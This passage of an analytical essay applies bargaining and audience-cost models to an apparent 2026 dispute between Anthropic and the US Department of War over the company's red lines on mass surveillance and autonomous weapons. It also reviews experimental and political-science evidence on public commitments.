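The formula for p suggests why such weak commitments can win a concession on price. A seller can ask for slightly more than the buyer wants to pay, and the buyer has little to gain by risking the sale over the difference. If the restricted deal in the example were worth 98 to the government, a probability of 0.04 would be enough to make the government yield. But a ban on mass surveillance cannot be divided into small concessions, so a company whose red line few people believe may well get nothing for it.

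Announcing a red line is also a gamble for the lab, which gets a certain 10 if it says nothing. A lab with a breaking cost of 25 gets 40 if the government yields and 0 if it does not, so it needs at least a one in four chance that the government will yield. A lab with a breaking cost of 5 gets 40 or 5, so it needs only a one in seven chance. Bluffing is the safer gamble because a bluffer can still take the unrestricted deal if the bluff fails. Governments therefore have good reason to discount an announcement by itself and to look for other evidence of the lab's breaking cost.

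### When a bigger retreat costs more

In the worked example, the lab either keeps its word or breaks it and takes a fixed loss. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) analyses negotiations in which people can retreat by a little or a lot. Two players dividing a cake simultaneously announce the shares they want. Each can later accept less, but the more she retreats, the greater her loss from doing so. The model uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the division with the largest product of the two players' gains over no agreement, and takes the losses from retreating into account.

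Under certain assumptions about those costs, the model has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of announcements that neither player would want to change given the other's. A player's equilibrium share always increases with her marginal cost of revoking, the extra cost of retreating one step further. In his less technical article, Muthoo illustrates this with two governments that dispute a piece of territory. A minority government in a strong democracy might find backing down very costly, while an unelected government might hardly mind. The elected government can then expect more of the land.

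Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, changed what happens after the players make incompatible demands. In place of the formula there is a second stage, in which each player either sticks to her demand or accepts what the other has left for her. If both stick, they get nothing. Suppose that retreating costs player 1 an amount k1 for each unit of cake she gives up, and costs player 2 an amount k2. In equilibrium their shares, z1 and z2, add up to the whole cake and satisfy

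k2 / (1 + k1) ≤ z2 / z1 ≤ (1 + k2) / k1.

If the costs k1 and k2 are both 1, player 1 can get anywhere from one third to two thirds of the cake. If k1 rises to 3 and k2 stays at 1, her range narrows and shifts up to 60 to 80 percent. As both costs become very large, the range shrinks to a single division, with the cake split in the ratio of k1 to k2.

Dutta also found that greedy demands can backfire, because leaving the other player too little can strengthen that player's commitment. Suppose k1 and k2 are both 1 again and player 1 demands 90 percent. Player 2 can then demand 30 percent. If player 2 backed down, she would get the remaining 10 percent but lose 20 for retreating, which is worse than getting nothing, so she holds firm. If player 1 backs down, he gets 70 percent and loses 20, which is better than nothing, so he gives way.

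Something like this may have happened with the all-lawful-uses clause. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, so the department stood to gain a good deal by accepting. Anthropic, however, could not accept the department's demand without abandoning both red lines. By Dutta's reasoning, such a complete demand makes the other side more likely to hold out. The comparison is loose because permitted uses cannot be divided like a cake, although a list of restrictions can be made longer or shorter.

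In a later model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023), players can make new demands whenever a round ends without agreement. Players still do better if they have more to lose by conceding or are more patient. The model assumes that a player is penalized for openly accepting the other's offer but not for making a softer demand in the next round. Dutta supports this assumption with the talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters in the 1980s. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room for compromise. In a later round they avoided the question of sovereignty and had much more room, although they were in effect backing down. An AI company whose red line names a particular use, such as mass surveillance, would find it harder to avoid the issue.

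These models assume that players take as much as their position allows, but real people seem to take less. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena, Germany, play three versions of a game about dividing €12. One player proposed a division, and the other accepted or refused it. If the responder refused, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to refuse anything below a certain amount, which the proposer saw before making an offer.

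A purely selfish responder should have insisted on €10, since the proposer could get only €2 by holding out, but no responder did. Across the two versions that allowed commitment, responders bound themselves to about €6.40 on average, close to an equal split. They still used the device to ask for more than the minimum that responders would accept in the ordinary version. In the later rounds of these two versions, failed deals wasted almost none of the money. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the results best. Students dividing a few euros are in a very different position from a defence ministry, but a bargainer who wants a concession may do better to ask for less than the theory allows.

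### Tactic or principle

In the worked example, the lab would willingly take the unrestricted deal if it had not bound itself, but Anthropic described its own position as a matter of conscience. Suppose a lab dislikes the disputed uses so much that an unrestricted deal is worth −15 to it from the start. It will refuse even if there is no penalty for breaking a public commitment. The government again has to choose between 70 and 50, and it learns this from the lab's public statement, but the statement does not change what the lab would do.

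The two kinds of lab look alike from outside. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 27 February that Amodei "has held firm" on autonomous weapons and surveillance, which could describe a man of principle or a good tactician equally well. Schelling thought that even the bargainer may not know which he is. A buyer may feel resolved not to go above $16,000 partly because he is convinced that the seller will give in. If the seller does, the buyer can say afterwards that he meant it, and nobody finds out what he would have done if the seller had refused.

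There is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere about its red lines. It had prohibited both uses since 2024, long before the dispute, and Amodei defended the limits in private emails as well as in public. This is not conclusive, since a careful negotiator would defend the limits in private even if they were only a tactic.

A better test might be whether a company speaks out when it has little hope of a concession. Announcing a red line takes nothing from a sincere lab, which would refuse the unrestricted deal anyway, but makes a tactical lab give up a guaranteed payoff of 10. If the government yields less than one time in seven, neither of the tactical labs in the example should draw a line, so only the sincere one would. Anthropic's refusal looks sincere by that test, because it came two days after Hegseth spelled out the penalties. But the company may have misjudged its chances, or may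 already have said too much in public to back down easily.

How a government should respond depends on whether the red line is a bargaining tactic or a sincere objection. If it is a tactic, officials can try to make it easier for the company to retreat by keeping the talks secret or offering it an excuse. Schelling suggested helping an opponent show that a moderate concession is consistent with his earlier position. These steps will not move a company that simply does not want the deal, but it might respond to evidence about the use it objects to, such as proof that a model had become reliable enough to control a weapon.

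A sincere company may also have reason to bind itself. If its leaders change or it runs short of money, an unrestricted deal that was once worth −15 to it might come to be worth 10. The company would still refuse the deal if it had published its red line and would lose 25 by abandoning it.

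## What makes a company's promise costly to break

In the worked example, a red line helps the lab only if retreating would cost it more than 10, and the example assumes a figure for that cost. In practice, much of this breaking cost is audience cost, the part imposed by people watching, such as employees, customers or voters. Political scientists have studied audience cost mainly in leaders who threaten foreign states.

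Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis between two states as a contest of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and a leader who backs down incurs an audience cost that grows as the public confrontation goes on. This cost is separate from the loss of the disputed thing itself, which stays the same throughout the crisis. A leader who is willing to incur higher audience costs shows that he cares about the issue. These costs can also give him a reason to fight that he lacked at the start, because after enough public demands he would lose more by backing down than by fighting.

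Anthropic's public statements built up in a similar way, and each would have made a later retreat more embarrassing. Amodei wrote about red lines in general terms in January 2026 and named two specific uses in February. After the penalties, the company vowed that no "intimidation or punishment from the Department of War" would make it give way, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

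### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can show resolve, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he later backs down. He sinks costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilizing troops, that he can't recover whatever he does next.

Suppose the lab in the worked example has no red line but spends 5 on a costly gesture, such as turning away other military work. Its payoffs from an unrestricted deal, a restricted deal and no deal fall from 10, 40 and 0 to 5, 35 and −5. It still gains 10 by accepting the unrestricted deal rather than refusing, so it would still accept. The gesture can at most change what the government believes, because a lab that cared little about the restriction would be less likely to spend the money. A breaking cost lowers only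 the payoff from giving in. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by making costly gestures, although tying their hands carries a greater risk of war.

Publishing a red line costs very little, so it works mainly by tying the company's hands, which means backing down later would do the company more harm. Anthropic also sank costs when it accepted the loss of government business. That is some evidence of resolve, but money already lost does not make retreat more expensive. Further losses were a reason to give in, because Anthropic might have prevented them by accepting the department's terms.

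### Experiments on broken threats and promises

Audience costs are hard to find in the historical record because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid making threats they might have to take back. The heaviest penalties may therefore never occur. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by putting experiments into opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to use force and then did not. American troops stayed home in both versions, but approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

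Tomz varied the invader's power, motives and type of government and the American interests at stake, and found a penalty for backing down under a wide range of conditions. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further. Among respondents who disapproved, 72 percent said they objected to the president saying one thing and doing another. Researchers who repeated the basic experiment in seven democracies in 2023 found the same effect in every country, though on average it was about half the original size.

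A red line is a promise not to do something, unlike a threat to act. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested both kinds of statement on 2,226 Americans recruited online. Respondents read about a president who either threatened to intervene in a foreign war or said that the United States would stay out, and who then either sent troops or did not. Some also read that the president had changed course because of new information, and that military experts agreed.

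| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| would stay out | stayed out | 51% | |
| threatened force | stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| threatened force | sent troops | 53% | |
| would stay out | sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A fair comparison is between presidents who ended up doing the same thing. By that comparison, making an empty threat lowered a president's popularity by 22 points, and breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12. The penalty for breaking the promise almost disappeared when the president did so because of new information. A president who dropped a threat because of new information was more popular than one who had never made it.

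Even the 12 points may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that a repeat of the experiment in summer 2021 again found a penalty for empty threats but none for breaking a promise to stay out. So the evidence is weakest for the kind of statement that most resembles a red line. Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have heard "stay out" as "stay out for now". A company that rules out a use whatever the customer offers is less likely to be understood that way, and might face a larger penalty for reversing.

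The result about new information applies to Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons, because more reliable models would give the company a respectable reason to drop it.

### Do audiences care about the promise or the policy?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, for audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders usually leave the time, place and response in their threats vague, and if they retreat they can explain that the opponent did something slightly different from what they had warned against. The paper also found that publics care more about a policy's results than about whether a leader kept his word. It found no case in which a public that preferred peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs did appear, the public had already wanted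 a hard line.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an audience cost. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that people may punish a leader for being inconsistent or for having threatened force at all. Tomz's comparison can't separate the two, because the president who stayed out neither threatened force nor acted inconsistently. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes research with a third explanation, that voters mostly care whether a leader seems competent.

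Defenders of the theory reply that historians cannot see the threats that leaders were too cautious to make. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) therefore estimates audience costs by fitting a model of escalation, in which countries look ahead, to real disputes. A country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting peace to last. A company would probably reason similarly, since an embarrassing retreat gains it little if the government will return with another demand next year.

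Snyder and Borghard also doubted that opponents notice audience costs. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who took no action against a US military base, with or without having threatened it first. Respondents expected an empty threat to lower the leader's approval among his own people by 28.6 percentage points. Whether he ran a democracy or a dictatorship made no clear difference. Ordinary respondents, then, understand audience costs, though officials in the middle of a dispute may give them little weight. On 4 March, six days after Amodei's public refusal, Michael still thought a deal was close. Either he doubted that Anthropic's audiences would punish a compromise, or he thought the right wording would satisfy them.

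The objection about policy is more serious for a company. Suppose the unrestricted deal in the worked example is worth 10 to the lab but would drive away employees worth 12. The lab would refuse the deal even if it had announced nothing. These employees object to the work itself, so a public promise adds little to what they would do. The promise can still matter because employees can learn from it what to look for, and they can't resign over a clause they don't know about.

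### Employees

A small number of people with rare skills build an AI company's models, and its rivals would gladly hire them. They can also leave to start a rival, as when former OpenAI employees, many of them worried about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021.

Google's experience with Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, is the best evidence that employees can change a company's policy on military work. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that Google declined to renew the contract in 2018 and pledged not to use AI in weapons because so many employees protested. But Google had no such pledge to break when it took the contract. Its employees were objecting to the work itself, as Snyder and Borghard would expect, and the promise came afterwards as part of the settlement.

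In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. It accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". According to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*, more than 600 people signed. Both companies already had contracts to supply AI models to the military, so the signers were criticizing a customer of their own employers, though signing a letter is much easier than resigning.

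There is less evidence about what Anthropic's own employees would have done if it had given in. O'Brien thought Amodei could lose the trust of talented people who had joined because of the company's safety promises. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the refusal had won support from employees and could help with recruiting. These are reasonable predictions by journalists, not measurements of hiring or departures. The prediction about departures seems safer, because Anthropic had selected for people who would mind if it gave in.

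### Customers

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the President's order against Anthropic, and customers reacted within a day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate. One-star reviews rose by 775 percent. Claude's US downloads grew by 37 percent on Friday and by another 51 percent on Saturday, when Claude became the top app in Apple's US store. On Monday it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

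The effect on ChatGPT's user numbers was much smaller. Its daily US app users fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but this left them only 2 percent below the previous week. Visits to its US website fell 17 percent from the previous week. Worldwide, daily app users rose 3 percent on Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude could make a large percentage gain while ChatGPT lost very little.

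Claude was also rising in the rankings of Apple's US app store before the refusal. It ranked 124th on 28 January and had climbed most of the way to the top by 22 February. Fortune (2026) reported that daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year, but that period includes weeks when few customers could have heard of the dispute.

The QuitGPT campaign to boycott ChatGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action". DesignRush's *Anthropic's Pentagon Contract Fallout* makes clear that this figure included people who had only shared a post. The backlash still had some effect on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company would revise the contract's language on surveillance. He apologized for rushing, which is consistent with the theory that audiences punish incompetence.

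These figures show customers rewarding Anthropic for keeping a red line and punishing OpenAI for accepting military work, although some also complained that Altman had supported Anthropic's stand shortly before signing. They don't measure the punishment of a company that abandoned a red line, but they are a rough guide to what Anthropic might have suffered if it had signed. By early March Anthropic probably had more to lose, because some of its new customers had come because it refused and could leave just as quickly.

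Users can easily leave one AI assistant for another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users of AI assistants, 82.4 percent of whom used at least two models. The respondents were unusually keen on technology, but the finding helps explain both the speed of the reaction and its modest size. Someone who already has both apps can favour one for a while without deleting the other, and can return just as easily.

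Some business customers had good reason to want a compromise, because they supply the department or worried about being associated with Anthropic after the government's measures. This made it harder for the company to hold firm.

### Investors, the charter and the law

Investors also have mixed motives. They would lose if a retreat drove away employees or customers, but they would gain from a larger contract and an end to the penalties. The investors who raised concerns with Anthropic were worried about the penalties, which a compromise might have ended. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic was also heading toward an expected initial public offering when it refused, so it had future shareholders to consider. Neither current investors nor future shareholders had an obvious reason to punish a profitable compromise.

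A company's charter could in principle bind it more firmly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. But Delaware law, which governs the company, gives directors wide discretion over that balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The charter therefore gives directors a good defence if shareholders complain that a refusal lost money, but does much less to stop them from giving way. Anthropic also has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. They could replace directors if they thought a particular contract abandoned the company's purpose.

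Laws against deceptive statements apply to a company that publicly maintains a promise while secretly breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against claims that mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated an earlier order by deceiving users about their control over their data. Shareholders can also sue a listed company for misleading them, although courts often dismiss cases about vague statements of values.

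A company can largely avoid this risk by announcing that its policy has changed before it acts on the change. The law therefore gives some protection against a company that publishes a red line and then secretly signs a contract without it, though that protection is limited if the contract is classified. The FTC would also be unlikely to sue a company over a concession the administration had just demanded, because the President appoints the FTC's members.

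### Two pledges that changed

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons. It cited international competition in AI and the need for democracies to lead. Later that year the Defense Department gave awards worth up to $200 million each to four companies, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google's customers did not seem to hold the reversal against it a year later, when US downloads of its Gemini app rose by 9 percent while ChatGPT users were protesting about military contracts.

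Employees forced Google out of a contract in 2018 but did not stop it from later dropping the whole pledge. By then, many of the protesters had probably left, and Google had chosen a moment when there was no particular contract to protest. It also cited new circumstances, and in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, that kind of explanation removed most of the penalty.

Anthropic relaxed one of its promises in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public safety rules first issued in 2023, had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version it published in late February 2026 no longer committed it to stop while competitors continued. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer would not make the world safer if less careful ones went ahead.

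Critics objected to the change in Anthropic's scaling policy, but Claude's downloads rose sharply a few days later. Many of the new customers admired Anthropic for keeping its word, and either had not noticed the policy change or did not mind it. The policy is long and technical, and so harder to remember than "no mass surveillance of Americans". Anthropic had also changed it at a time of its own choosing and given its reasons. Snyder and Borghard write that a retreating leader can excuse himself by saying he changed course under a rule and not under duress. Amodei could hardly have said that on 27 February, with a public deadline hours away. By setting that deadline, Hegseth had probably made the retreat he was demanding more damaging.

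A company that can change one promise with little harm to itself may still be unable to change another. An official who noticed Anthropic's revised scaling policy might reasonably have wondered how firm the company's other promises were, but the consequences for Anthropic are very different in the two cases.

### How long the cost lasts

Patell and Guest examined whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the problems they identify also affect companies. First, standard models of signalling assume that a party's aims stay the same, but leaders change their minds and get replaced. Second, a cost large enough to deter a party from breaking a promise today may be too small later, when there is more to gain by breaking it. A company might give up a $200 million contract to keep a red line, then abandon the red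 line when billions are at stake.

Customers can penalize a company within hours, but their reaction may not last. Sensor Tower's figures cover only the first few days, ending on 3 March, and people who use several assistants have little reason to keep up a boycott. A brief reaction may be enough to help a company resist an ultimatum that expires in three days, but it is much less likely to make the company keep its promise a year later. The charter and the law last longer, but they leave directors free to change policy openly, and investors may well prefer that directors do so.

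Employees are probably the group best able to hold a company to its promise for several years, if they joined because of the promise and would be hard to replace. Even so, Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. A government that can do without the disputed uses for a while might accept a restricted contract and ask again after the staff and leadership have changed.

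## When both sides have committed

In the worked example, only the lab can bind itself. The government hears about the red line, compares 70 with 50, and decides. But a government can also stake its reputation on a position. If both sides do so before either can react, a tactic that would have won a concession for one side acting alone may leave them with no deal. Schelling's buyer and seller, whose binding letters crossed in the post, reached no deal by accident. Economists have since shown that two careful negotiators may run the same risk knowingly.

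### Crawford's model

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's argument into a formal model in 1982. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, explains and slightly simplifies the model. Two players divide a pie, each demanding a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands fit within the pie, both players get what they asked for. If not, each privately learns her breaking cost, then either sticks to her demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves her. If both stick, they get nothing.

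The players commit themselves before they know how much backing down would hurt them. An AI company is in much the same position. It can guess how employees and customers will respond to a public promise, but it finds out only after making one.

Crawford could not solve the model for every possible breaking cost, so he assumed that the cost would be either zero or so high that the player would never retreat. Let q be the probability that the cost is high. A large q makes deadlock easier to avoid, even though it makes retreat less likely, because the players can then settle on modest, compatible demands. In Dutta's version, if q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse.

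Suppose that player 2 asks for half the pie. Player 1 can also ask for half and be sure of getting it, or she can ask for 65 percent and hope that only she is bound by her demand. If each player has a 30 percent chance of being bound, both are bound only 9 percent of the time, and asking for 65 percent gets her about 52 percent of the pie on average. If the chance is 70 percent, both are bound 49 percent of the time and her average falls to 29 percent. These averages use Dutta's assumption that if both players back down, they split whatever is left over. Players who will probably be bound therefore have more reason to limit their demands than players who probably won't be.

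When q is high, large demands can be an equilibrium as well as modest ones. With q at 0.7, for example, if each player demands 85 percent, neither can gain by asking for less, given the other's demand. They fail to agree 49 percent of the time, and each averages about a quarter of the pie when she could have had half. The model does not determine which equilibrium two players will reach. That depends on what each expects of the other.

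### Why both sides commit anyway

In a later model, the players cannot settle on modest demands. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, let each side choose whether to attempt a commitment, at a small cost, and assumed that each attempt succeeds with probability q. They repeatedly eliminated any strategy that always does worse than some alternative. If attempts can fail, the only outcome that survives is one in which both sides attempt to commit and reach an impasse with probability q².

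With q at 0.7, the possibilities are as follows.

| | Company bound (70%) | Company not bound (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government bound (70%) | impasse: 49% | government gets its way: 21% |
| Government not bound (30%) | company gets its way: 21% | neither is bound: 9% |

A company that commits alone gets its way 70 percent of the time. If the government also commits, that falls to 21 percent, and the most likely result is no deal.

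To see why both sides try to commit, suppose they are dividing 100, a side that commits demands all of it, and two uncommitted sides split it evenly. If neither tries to commit, each gets 50. If only one tries, it averages 85 and the other averages 15. If both try, each averages 25.5. Each side therefore does better by trying, whatever the other does, because 85 is more than 50 and 25.5 is more than 15. Yet both would be better off if neither could try, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

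Both sides commit because commitments can fail. If commitments always succeeded, a player facing a committed opponent would get nothing whether she committed or not, so she would have no reason to commit. One side could then take everything. But if the opponent's attempt might fail, she can gain by having made a commitment of her own.

The political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar (2005) found a similar trap in public statements made before negotiations. If two negotiators would suffer about equally for breaking their word, each makes a high public demand, although both would be better off if neither did. In a later paper about disputes between states, *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, they found that war becomes possible when both sides use public commitments for leverage, even if neither hides anything from the other. They saw this as a reason to negotiate in secret.

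In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a player who gives in to a committed opponent gets nothing. In the worked example, a side that gives in still gets something, which can change whether the government tries to commit. Suppose the lab has attempted to commit and the government is deciding whether to do the same. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, and if neither side is bound, they are equally likely to sign either deal.

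If the lab is bound, which has a 70 percent chance, a government that is also bound gets 50 instead of 70. If the lab is not bound, which has a 30 percent chance, a bound government gets 100 instead of an average of 85. The expected loss from being bound is 0.7 × 20 = 14 and the expected gain is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, so the government should keep its freedom to yield.

But suppose officials value the restricted deal at only 55. The expected loss falls to 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and the expected gain rises to 0.3 × 22.5 = 6.75. They should then commit as well, even though an impasse is quite likely. By the same reasoning, the lab should hold back if an unrestricted deal is worth 10 to it, but commit if that deal is worth only 5. A collision is most likely when each side sees little value in the deal the other wants.

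Dutta's more basic objection to Ellingsen and Miettinen's model is that it is easy to see what could force a negotiator to stick to a demand, but hard to see why she would have to back down with some fixed probability, whatever the other side does. In his own version, the cost of breaking a commitment can take any value in a range, and both players learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to hold to their demands. No equilibrium ends in impasse if the two costs are certain to be equal, or if they are independent and high costs are likely enough. The risk of deadlock therefore depends a good deal on how well each side can judge the other's cost of backing down, which governments and AI companies usually judge badly.

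### Harsher demands

Players in Dutta's version avoid deadlock partly because a greedy demand makes it harder for the opponent to retreat, as it does in his model of the divided cake. A greedy demand has the same effect in Dutta's later model of competing commitments, where the prospect of another round gives the opponent a further reason to hold out.

Suppose that player 2 has demanded 50 out of 100, that she loses another point to embarrassment for each point she gives up, and that she expects another round of bargaining to be worth 20 to her. Player 1 demands 60 and will not move. If player 2 gives in, she gets 40 and loses 10 for retreating, which leaves her with 30. That is more than 20, so she accepts. If player 1 had demanded 70, giving in would have left her with only 30 − 20 = 10, so she would have held out for the next round, and player 1 would have missed the deal available at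 60.

Dutta found that players who know each other well agree at once. He models them as pairs who drop any plan if another would make both better off. Other pairs may take several rounds to agree. In some equilibria with delay, the players start with extreme demands and gradually soften them. Whenever players agree, they divide the whole pie, so any loss comes from delay.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

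Delay can also help a negotiator who is only pretending to be committed. In a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000), each player thinks there is some chance that the other is stubborn and will never accept less than a certain share. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, explain that an ordinary player can force concessions by imitating a stubborn one, though this delays agreement. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) notes that models of this kind normally assume a stubborn player never changes her demand. A player who softens her demand even slightly therefore reveals that she is not stubborn.

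Suppose two evenly matched players each demand 60 percent of a deal's value, which falls by 5 percent with every month of delay. A player who gives in today gets 40. If she waits a month, she loses about 2, but she gains 20 if the other gives in first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other has roughly a 10 percent chance of giving in each month, and in equilibrium the players give in at about that rate. If each initially saw a 10 percent chance that the other would never give in, a year without a concession would raise that figure to more than a third. A bluff therefore becomes more convincing the longer it lasts, but the delay also makes the deal worth less to both players.

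Miettinen and Perea cite a result by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that outside options may remove the effect of a reputation for stubbornness altogether. A government with another supplier ready can leave instead of waiting to find out whether a company is bluffing.

The length of the delay also depends on how long commitments last. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that persist but lapse at random moments. The negotiators end up in a war of attrition, each holding out and hoping the other will weaken first. Miettinen and Perea let every commitment expire at the end of each round, as when two organisations send delegates with instructions and issue new ones if the meeting fails. The players then agree immediately. The player making the offer does best not to commit, because she can see the other's commitment and offer exactly that amount. A public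 promise, however, is unlikely to expire when a meeting ends.

Governments and suppliers also bargain repeatedly, and each contract becomes the starting point for the next. Pei (2025) modelled this situation in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* and found a more hopeful result. If the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half the surplus in almost every period. The model also has other equilibria, though, and it is unclear how a ban on mass surveillance could be divided in half.

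### Commitments in the laboratory

In experiments, people who can commit have done better than most of these models imply. In one version of the game that Chlaß and Miettinen ran in Jena, the proposer and the responder made irrevocable commitments at the same time. If their commitments added up to more than the €12 available, the deal failed. Each student played 16 rounds, with a new opponent each time.

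Many proposers committed themselves, typically to an equal split. In theory they should not have, because they made their offer afterwards and could have waited to see what the responder had insisted on. When both sides could commit, responders were less likely to demand more than half, and more likely to choose an equal split, than when only they could commit.

With commitments, the impasse rate fell close to zero in the late rounds. In the ordinary version, proposers made greedier offers as the rounds went on, and responders still rejected enough of them to waste a significant amount of money. The ability to commit seems to have helped by showing proposers, before they made an offer, what the responder would refuse.

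The experiment does not establish that mutual commitment is safer than the theorists thought. Unlike in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the students' commitments always succeeded, so nobody could gamble on the other side's attempt failing. The students also had an obvious fair division to aim for, but in a dispute over permitted uses, each side can consider a different division fair. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions and might well have thought that it had already met the department more than halfway. The department could regard the law as the fair dividing line.

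Not every experiment has found such caution. In the study by Chen and colleagues, players chose their own penalties for backing down. The proposer could commit too, and some responders knew about this before choosing their own penalties. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this knowledge made no difference to how the responders committed. People who ignore the other side's commitment when choosing their own are more likely to end up in a deadlock.

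Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy (2001) in which players bargained through delegates. A player who sent a delegate did better if the other side could see the delegate's incentives. Only one side at a time used a delegate, so two delegates with incompatible instructions could not clash.

### The January memorandum as a counter-commitment

Under Secretary Michael was in effect a delegate with public instructions. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth told senior leaders that they must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put the "any lawful use" term into contracts. The department already knew which constraints Anthropic wanted to keep.

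One can read this as a counter-commitment. Michael could now say, like Schelling's agent with a $16,000 limit, that he had no authority to agree to exceptions. Hegseth had also staked his reputation on the position in front of the whole department and every other supplier.

But the memorandum may not have been aimed at Anthropic. It is a six-page strategy, mostly about data, computing power, hiring and speed. The contract term takes up part of one sentence, and Hegseth did not name the company. A department with several AI suppliers also has ordinary reasons to want the same terms from all of them. The effect on the negotiations would have been similar whatever he intended.

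The department could have made an exception to the memorandum if it wanted one. Hegseth could have amended it with another memorandum, whereas the American diplomats in Schelling's example were bound by an act of Congress. He had also told Michael's office to set up a board that could waive requirements not set by statute, although the board was meant to speed up the use of AI, and it would have been strange to use it against the Secretary's own contract term. Nor did the memorandum require an answer from Anthropic by 27 February. Its 180 days ran until early July, and Hegseth chose the earlier deadline himself.

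The memorandum also gave the department a reason to compromise. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. If a leading developer insisted on usage limits, he could not have both its latest models and a ban on such limits. But he also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which left little room for Amodei's argument that the models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

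The department's position hardened over the following weeks. In his post of 27 February, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced in full, Hegseth wrote that it "has never wavered and will never waver". In Abreu and Gul's model, both a stubborn player and one imitating stubbornness would behave this way. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, has since made retreat harder still, because a secretary can revise his own order much more easily than the President's. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies.

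### Applying the models to early 2026

Crawford's assumption that negotiators do not know how firmly they are bound fits both sides fairly well. Hegseth could have changed his order, and Anthropic had just relaxed a different promise. Neither could be sure how much the other would suffer by retreating. Anthropic learned something about its own position only after its refusal brought in new customers. Nobody has measured q for either side, so the 49 percent figure illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for this dispute.

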